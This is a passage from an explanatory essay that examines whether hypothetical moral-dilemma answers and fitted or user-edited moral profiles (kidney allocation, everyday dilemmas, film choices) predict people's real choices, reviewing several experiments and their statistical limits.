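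The emotional explanation usually starts from the economist George Loewenstein's idea of a hot–cold empathy gap, in which calm people underestimate how much strong feelings will affect them. This could explain why someone who has calmly promised to give up £20 finds it hard to part with the money. But emotion can also push people towards their stated ideals. Science News' *Shocking experiment shows talk is cheap* describes another version of the shock experiment, which FeldmanHall ran in a brain scanner. Participants kept an average of £15.77 when they saw only the victim's hand, and £11.55 when they also saw the face. People who only imagined the choice kept about £4. Seeing the face probably made the choice more emotional, yet it brought behaviour closer to the hypothetical answers.

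The mouse experiment is also hard to reconcile with the common theory that people refuse to sacrifice one for many because of their emotional response to causing harm. If that were so, real mice should have led to more refusals, but 16% of people refused, compared with 34% when the dilemma was hypothetical. One could reply that pity for the five mice was stronger than reluctance to hurt the one. But with enough emotions to choose from, one can explain a gap in either direction after seeing the result. The theory would be useful only if it predicted beforehand which emotion would be stronger.

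There is less evidence about how being watched affects what people do. FeldmanHall and colleagues asked 15 of the participants who made decisions with real money how closely they had felt observed. Those who felt more observed tended to keep slightly more money, the opposite of what one would expect if they were protecting their reputations, but the association was not significant and the sample was tiny. In the mouse experiment, the experimenter stayed in the room, which may have put pressure on students to act or not to act. None of these studies randomly varied whether anyone was watching. People who answer hypothetical questions may also want to look good to the researcher, so observation could distort the answers, the actions or both.

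Whether an action is acceptable and whether a person would do it are different questions, and the answers can differ. In *Discrepancies between judgment and choice of action in moral dilemmas*, Tassy, Oullier and colleagues (2013) gave 240 people 24 hypothetical dilemmas and asked either whether an action was acceptable or whether they would do it. Participants' relationship to the victim influenced what they said they would do more than what they called acceptable. A woman might think it acceptable to sacrifice her brother to save five strangers but know that she wouldn't do it. If she then saves her brother, she has acted as she said she would, but a profile built from her judgments of what is acceptable would have predicted the wrong choice.

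No single explanation fits all of these results. Before trusting a hypothetical question, it is probably more useful to check whether it gives people the same options and information as the real decision and whether it asks what they would do rather than what is right.

### A wrong average is not a wrong ranking

Hypothetical answers can be wrong about a group's average and still show which people are more generous. Suppose that in an imagined choice between keeping some money and sparing a stranger pain, keeping the money scores 1 point lower than sparing the stranger for Ana and 2 points lower for Ben. The logistic formula then gives Ana a 27% chance of keeping the money and Ben a 12% chance. If real money adds 2 points to the score for keeping it for each of them, the chances rise to 73% and 50%. The predictions from their hypothetical answers were far too low for both, but they correctly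 ranked Ben as less likely to keep the money.

If real money affects people in roughly the same way, a shift like this is easy to correct. The researcher can offer some of the participants a real choice, measure the average shift, and apply it to everyone. But if real money adds nothing for Ana and 3 points for Ben, who mostly wanted to sound kind, their chances of keeping the money become 27% and 73%. No single correction for the whole group would have predicted that Ben is now much more likely than Ana to keep it.

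A profile can also fail in the opposite way, by predicting the average correctly without distinguishing between people. In the mouse experiment, a profile that gave every student an 84% chance of pressing the button would do this.

Most of the evidence here is about averages. FeldmanHall and colleagues put different people in the real and hypothetical groups, so their experiment can't show whether the people who promised most would have given most. The mouse experiment and *Beyond Hypotheticals* both linked individuals' answers to their behaviour, but their results conflict on whether the answers helped predict that behaviour.

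A weak link between one person's answers and one act is hard to interpret, because a single act is an unreliable measure. Statisticians describe the effect with this formula:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the answers × reliability of the act)

The ten dilemmas in the mouse experiment had a reliability of 0.86 on a scale from 0 to 1. Nobody knows the reliability of the button press, since each student decided only once. If it was about 0.37, the average week-to-week correlation for a single question in Hufe and Weishaar's study, a perfect correlation between the students' principles and their usual conduct would appear as only 0.56, and a true correlation of 0.2 would appear as 0.11. Bostyn and Roets calculate that their experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of about 0.15, so it could easily have missed one of 0.11.

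A fairer test would compare a profile with a person's behaviour across many occasions. *On the External Validity of Social Preference Games* (Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez, 2019) came closer to this than most studies. Its participants played several economic games, faced situations outside the games where they could behave generously, and reported their past behaviour. Their choices in the games explained little of what they did in those situations or of the past behaviour they reported.

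The games used real money, so hypothetical bias can't be the reason. What people do with an experimenter's money under strict rules may be a poor guide to how they treat a stranger who asks for help. Earlier research found that people who cooperate in one game tend to cooperate in others. Both results can be true if the games partly measure how someone behaves in games. Even dilemmas with real stakes would therefore need to resemble the situations in which the moral profile will be used.

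A profile can also include a consideration that affects people's judgments but not their behaviour. In hypothetical dilemmas, people object much more to pushing someone into danger than to flipping a switch. *Beyond Hypotheticals* found that participants' behaviour did not depend on whether they had to harm the person up close or could do it from a distance. Similarly, in another version of the orphanage experiment, Colman and colleagues found that participants judged it less permissible to drag a child's photograph into the path of the threat than to click a switch, but the rates at which they did each were not significantly different. Neither experiment involved serious injury, and a non-significant result does not rule out a difference. But if someone's profile gives heavy weight to hands-on harm, we should be wary of using it to predict how they would act.

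### Which shows what a person values?

Suppose a woman says she would spend all £20 to spare a stranger pain, and then keeps £12 of it. One could argue that keeping the £12 shows what she really values. A weight in a moral profile is supposed to measure what she would give up for something else, and only the second choice made her give anything up. When she first answered, she may have wanted to sound kind or misjudged how much she would want the money.

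But what someone does on one occasion may not be what she thinks she ought to do. She might keep the money and be ashamed of it that evening. Or she might be behind on her rent, in which case keeping the £12 may reflect her finances more than how much she cares about a stranger's pain. People can also behave better than their values. A man who sees nothing wrong with cheating may refrain because he thinks the experimenter will notice.

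The mouse experiment offers some evidence that answers reflect what people believe is right even when they don't predict what people do. Students who had found sacrifices more acceptable in the written dilemmas reported less doubt and discomfort about their real decision and, if they pressed the button, pressed it sooner. We would expect this if the answers measured their principles but something else also influenced what they did. It isn't proof, because students who worry less might both rate sacrifices as more acceptable and feel calmer in front of the cages.

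One way to separate temptation from values is to let people commit themselves in advance. A week before the experiment, a researcher could offer the woman a binding choice to spend the full £20 on preventing shocks. If she accepts, she probably meant her promise, and keeping the money on the day, had she been free to, would have been a lapse by her own standards. If she declines but still says she would spend all of it, the researcher has more reason to doubt the promise, though not proof that she doesn't care, because she might reasonably want to keep her options open. The researcher could also give some participants enough money to remove any immediate financial pressure, and see whether their actions then match their answers more closely.

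Even after these tests, someone would still have to decide what the profile is for. If the aim is to predict how much a person will give to charity next year, the obvious place to start is her past donations, and what she says she ought to give can at most supplement them. If she wants advice on living up to her principles, the profile should rely mainly on what she says she ought to do, because an adviser that learned only from her conduct would treat every lapse as a preference and recommend that she repeat it.

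Software that acts for a person is a harder case, because it could act on hypothetical answers that she would never have followed herself. If an assistant gives away her medical appointment, she loses it because of an answer she gave when she had nothing to lose. Her past behaviour isn't a safe substitute, because she may have kept earlier appointments only because nobody asked her to give them up. The assistant could reasonably rely on her answers when dividing things between other people, at least where the questions resembled the decision. It should ask her first when she would be the one to lose something.

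## Do people recognise the profile as their own, and does correcting it help?

The priorities people say they have can differ from the weights fitted to their answers. In an experiment with everyday moral dilemmas, letting people correct their profiles made the predictions somewhat more accurate. In a parallel study about films, people also preferred their corrected profiles, even though the corrections did not improve predictions of their choices. A person's approval is therefore weak evidence that a profile is right.

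### Stated weights and fitted weights

At the end of the larger kidney study, Keswani and colleagues asked the 132 participants who had finished all five sessions how they had made their decisions. Participants rated the influence of each of the eight patient features on a seven-point scale from "strongly against" to "strongly in favor". They also ranked the features and could describe their strategy in words. The researchers compared these reports with each feature's importance in models fitted to the same person's choices. They measured importance with Shapley values, which divide the credit for a model's predictions among its features.

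The scores differed most from the fitted importances among people whose answers were most stable. Their choices depended on few features, but they reported being influenced by more. People with less stable answers used many features and also reported many, so the two matched more closely. The evidence for this pattern is thin, because the difference between the groups was borderline for the scores (p = 0.05) and not significant for the rankings (p = 0.65) or for the features people mentioned in their written strategies (p = 0.25).

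The scoring scale may have caused some of the gap. Suppose the model gives years of life gained 80% of the importance in a woman's decisions and four other features 5% each. The highest score she can give a feature is 3, and the lowest above zero is 1. If she gives life gained a 3 and each of the other four a 1, life gained gets 3 of her 7 points, or 43%. If the researchers converted scores into shares in this way, she would seem to overstate the minor features even though she reported them as accurately as the scale allowed. Rankings don't have this problem, which may be why the groups differed less on them.

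Even a real gap doesn't show which list is wrong. Suppose she says that drinking matters to her, but the model gives it almost no weight. She may be reporting what she thinks ought to matter, or remembering the one dilemma where drinking settled it. Or she may use drinking only to choose between patients who are otherwise about equal. Such pairs are very rare in a survey of random patients who differ on up to eight features. Her statement would then be true, and the model would still describe her answers in that survey well, but it would mispredict her answers in a survey full of near ties.

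A researcher could use each list to predict a new set of her answers. The list that predicts them more accurately better describes how she answers, but she could still think the other is a better statement of her values.

### What twenty people said they were doing

A score or a ranking leaves out the reasons behind it. In the interviews for *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, twenty Americans explained their reasons aloud. They imagined serving on a hospital committee writing rules for allocating kidneys, and chose one patient from each of three pairs. Two of the pairs had been contested in Boerstler and colleagues' surveys, and they divided the interviewees too, 14 to 6 and 12 to 8.

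Interviewees who took the same feature into account often had different reasons. Some considered drinking or smoking because a patient with those habits might not look after a new kidney, and others because they thought patients should answer for their past behaviour. A model could give both groups the same weight on drinking, but they might disagree about a man who drank heavily for years and has been sober for ten. Waiting time could likewise stand for urgency, for how long someone had suffered on dialysis, or for the fairness of a queue.

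Half of the interviewees used thresholds or otherwise adjusted a feature before counting it. One said that "the suffering is enormous in both situations", whether one child loses a parent or two do, and so counted only whether a patient had any dependants. Several considered waiting time important only once it reached about five years, because the interviewers had told them that patients on dialysis live five to ten years on average. Two counted dependants only when the children, or the patient, were young. A weighted sum can express rules like these only if the researcher first recodes the features for each person or adds combinations of features.

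Recoding can't fix every problem. One interviewee put years of life first and looked at the number of dependants only if the patients were close on years. Suppose that "close" means a difference of five years or less, and that someone with this rule has to choose between these patients:

| Patient | Years of life gained | Dependants |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 |
| B | 15 | 1 |
| C | 20 | 0 |

She would choose A over B and B over C, because the years are close and the first patient in each pair has more dependants. But she would choose C over A, because a difference of ten years isn't close. No model that gives each patient one fixed score, such as a weighted sum, can predict all three choices, because it would have to score A above B, B above C, and C above A.

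Four of the twenty interviewees changed their minds during the interview about whether a feature was relevant. Two changed their minds about dependants when the interviewer asked for their reasons. Another had said that working hours shouldn't matter, then noticed while comparing two patients that being able to work might indicate a better quality of life. A profile fitted to this person's later choice might have included working hours, and the same person would have rejected it at the start of the interview.

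Asking people directly for their weights did not work well. The interviewers described five ways of deciding, including following one's gut, applying if–then rules, and adding up weighted features. Many interviewees said adding up weighted features matched their own approach best, but they could say only which features counted for more, not by how much. Many also confused how they had decided with the policy they would recommend. The set-up may have encouraged this by asking them to make decisions and propose rules at the same time.

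The researchers learned more from the reasons people gave while choosing, though even these may not be the real reasons for their choices. One interviewee said that the pros and cons of two patients cancelled out, and so chose whoever had waited longest. This person may regularly follow that rule, or may have thought of the explanation after choosing. Each person made only three choices, which is too few to tell which.

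### A profile that people can edit

Wojtowicz and colleagues combined choices with self-reports. Their software infers weights from a person's choices, states the inferences in plain language, and lets the person correct them.

The software takes 100 pairs of possible actions, some similar and some very different, from a collection of everyday dilemmas. A language model writes five reasons for preferring each action, groups the reasons into themes, and condenses the themes into named dimensions, describing the two ends of each. It then compares actions on every dimension, for example by judging which of two is more private, and the Bradley–Terry formula turns these judgements into scores. A regression links the scores to a numerical representation of the text, so that the software can score an action from its wording.

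For moral dilemmas, the researchers used ten dimensions: moral integrity, social harmony, informality, adherence to tradition, efficiency, privacy, financial prudence, decisiveness, creativity and preference for structure. Harm, need and equality are missing. The researchers picked the dimensions on which the actions in the collection varied most, which may not be the ones that matter most to people.

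Some of the dimension names are also loaded. In the language model's description, a typical person at the low end of moral integrity puts outcomes ahead of ethical consistency. A thoughtful utilitarian could therefore read in her profile that she downplays moral integrity. Wojtowicz and colleagues acknowledge that the dimensions may reflect the language model's biases, and they did not check the dimensions against an independent list of values.

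For each of their 20 choices, the 450 participants said which of two actions was "more ethical or understandable". One group of 153 only made choices. For the other two groups, the software selected the three dimensions on which the options differed most and stated what the choice seemed to imply about each. Someone who had picked a much more private option would read "You prioritize privacy". The other possible levels were "value", "are neutral about", "underweight" and "downplay". One of these groups, with 146 people, could affirm or remove each statement, and the other, with 151, could change its level.

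These statements are crude because each is based on a single choice. Suppose a woman decides to keep a friend's secret out of loyalty, and the software infers that she prioritizes privacy. She can see the mistake and remove the statement, but she can't tell the software the real reason because loyalty isn't one of the ten dimensions.

The software then averages the levels a person has affirmed or chosen for each dimension, counting a removed statement as zero. After rescaling, these averages become a starting guess about her weights. The software looks for the weights that make the following total as small as possible:

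misfit to her choices + (λ/2) × (sum of squared weights) + (μ/2) × (sum of squared differences from the starting guess)

The number λ controls the penalty on large weights, and μ controls how much her edits count. If μ is zero, the profile depends only on her choices, and if μ is very large, it depends almost entirely on her edits.

### How much the edits helped

Wojtowicz and colleagues measured held-out accuracy by predicting each of a person's choices from the other 19. For the two groups that could edit, they compared profiles that used the edits with profiles that had the same dimensions but left out the edits.

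They also ran a parallel study in which 449 people chose between films, using dimensions such as emotional depth and humour. The table shows the results of editing in both studies. An asterisk marks a gain that was not statistically significant.

| Study and type of edit | Accuracy gain, tuned settings (points) | Accuracy gain, settings used in the experiment (points) | Preference for the edited profile |
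|---|---|---|---|
| Dilemmas, affirm or remove | +4.5 | +1.8 | +0.47 |
| Dilemmas, change the level | +2.3 | +1.1* | +0.64 |
| Films, affirm or remove | −0.7* | +0.1* | +1.07 |
| Films, change the level | +2.6 | +0.5* | +1.37 |

For the first column of gains, the researchers tuned settings such as μ on some participants and measured accuracy on others, which gives a fair estimate of what the method can achieve after a pilot study. The second column uses the settings from the experiment itself, which produced the profiles that participants saw and judged.

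The gains are modest. An improvement of 4.5 points means slightly less than one extra correct prediction for every 20 choices. It is also uncertain whether affirming and removing works better than changing levels, because the approximate 95% intervals overlap. Calculated from the published effect sizes, they are 2.6 to 6.4 points for affirming and removing and 0.1 to 4.5 points for changing levels.

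Predictions from 20 choices may have been fairly inaccurate even with the edits. Wojtowicz and colleagues also simulated people who cared about two or three of the ten dimensions and sometimes chose against the weights they gave them. Profiles of these simulated people predicted their choices on the dilemmas correctly 56–59% of the time without edits and about 62–63% with them. Real people may be easier or harder to predict, but edits can clearly improve predictions and still leave many of them wrong.

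At the end of the session, participants saw two summaries of their own priorities, one based only on their choices and one that also used their edits. They rated which they preferred on a six-point scale. The last column of the table gives the average rating, where a positive number means a preference for the edited profile. All four groups preferred the edited profile, about twice as strongly for films as for dilemmas.

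Participants also rated how accurately each profile predicted their choice in another pair, usually one on which the two profiles disagreed. The edited profile again got higher ratings, by 0.43 and 0.81 points for dilemmas and by 0.70 and 0.52 for films. Judging a prediction like "you would choose this action" is almost the same as making the choice, so these ratings test accuracy more directly than a general preference does. But each person rated only one prediction from each profile.

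### Accurate or agreeable?

In the film study, people who affirmed or removed statements clearly preferred the edited profile, but it predicted their choices no better under either set of settings. People who changed levels preferred their edited profile even more strongly, but under the settings that produced it, the gain in accuracy was too small to distinguish from zero.

They may have preferred the edited profile because they had helped to write it. Someone who has just removed "You downplay moral integrity" will probably dislike a summary that puts moral integrity near the bottom, whatever her choices suggest. Flattery could also have influenced them, since people are known to accept vague, mostly pleasant descriptions of themselves as accurate (the Barnum effect).

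The edited profiles may also have been better in ways that 20 choices were too few to show. A woman who loves comedies might have seen only two pairs in which one film was much funnier than the other. Adding her love of comedies to the profile would make it describe her better, but would hardly affect the measured accuracy.

The experiment can't separate these explanations, because both of the profiles people compared were their own. A stricter test would mix each person's profile with several strangers' profiles, all worded equally kindly, and ask them to pick out their own. If people did no better than chance, their approval would be little evidence of accuracy. If they did better, that would show the profile contains something specific about them, though they might have recognised a single distinctive weight while the rest were wrong.

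A person's approval of their profile is still useful for some purposes. If an adviser is meant to remind a woman of the principles she wants to live by, it matters whether she accepts the profile as a statement of them. But her acceptance doesn't show that the profile explains her past choices.

### Feeling too unusual for a profile

People may also reject an accurate profile. *Humans Feel Too Special for Machines to Score Their Morals* (Purcell and Bonnefon, 2022) reports four experiments on why people resist moral scoring by AI.

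In the first study, a representative sample of 446 British people answered questions about AI that would measure traits such as loyalty, generosity and sexism. About 40% found it unacceptable to measure moral traits this way, and 26% found it acceptable. The better someone expected the AI to be at measuring a trait, the more acceptable they found that measurement.

In the next two experiments, 495 and 496 Americans completed questionnaires about their moral values. The researchers classified each person as high or low on care, fairness, loyalty and authority, giving sixteen possible profiles. Participants saw their own profile and an unlabelled bar chart of how common all sixteen were, then guessed which bar was theirs. In the first experiment, 88% chose a bar that was too low. In the second, participants got a bonus for a correct answer but still tended to underestimate how common their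 profile was.

The 88% figure probably exaggerates how unusual people think they are, because even random guesses would be too low more often than too high. Most people have one of the more common profiles, so most of the other bars are lower than theirs. If the sixteen bars rose in equal steps, random guesses would be too low about 63% of the time and too high about 31% of the time. If nearly everyone in the sample had the most common profile, random guesses would be too low up to 94% of the time. But random guessers would choose the tallest bars as often as any others, whereas Purcell and Bonnefon found that very few participants thought their profile was among the most common. So people probably do overestimate how unusual they are.

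The bars may also be misleading because they are based on 131,015 Americans who had answered the same questions for the Your Morals research project and may not represent the country. A participant could therefore have chosen the wrong bar even if she was right about how rare her profile is among Americans.

It is unclear whether politics makes a difference. Purcell and Bonnefon write that liberals in the second of these experiments underestimated more than others, but their supplementary results show that liberals underestimated less than conservatives.

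The last experiment asked 506 Americans whether AI would be more accurate for people with typical or unique moral profiles. On a 100-point scale, the average answer was 17 points from the midpoint, on the side of typical profiles. The more strongly people believed this, the worse they expected AI to do at measuring their own profile. The relationship was weak, though. People whose belief was 10 points stronger expected AI to do only 1.3 points worse on average. One person interviewed about kidneys similarly worried that an AI would not share their thought process and might rank priorities differently.

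Purcell and Bonnefon conclude that people resist moral scoring partly because they feel too unusual for a machine to understand. This is plausible, but they used different samples to measure how unusual people thought they were and how well people expected AI to do, so the experiments don't show that the people who felt most unusual had the lowest expectations of AI. Participants also didn't judge the accuracy of a profile that software had fitted to their choices.

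If the conclusion is right, it should affect how people edit their profiles. A woman whose priorities are much like her neighbours' may find an accurate profile too ordinary and change it to make herself look more distinctive. This could happen often with hierarchical models, which start from the group average, though people with truly unusual views would be right to object.

Software could therefore treat each edit as a prediction to test. If a woman raises the weight her profile gives to effort, the software can later show her a new dilemma in which the edited and unedited profiles predict different choices. It should wait at least a few days and not remind her of the edit, because otherwise she might answer to match it. One answer would be weak evidence, but answers from many users would show which kinds of edits to trust. The software should rely less on edits that make people look more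 unusual if those edits predict choices worse than edits that make people look more typical.
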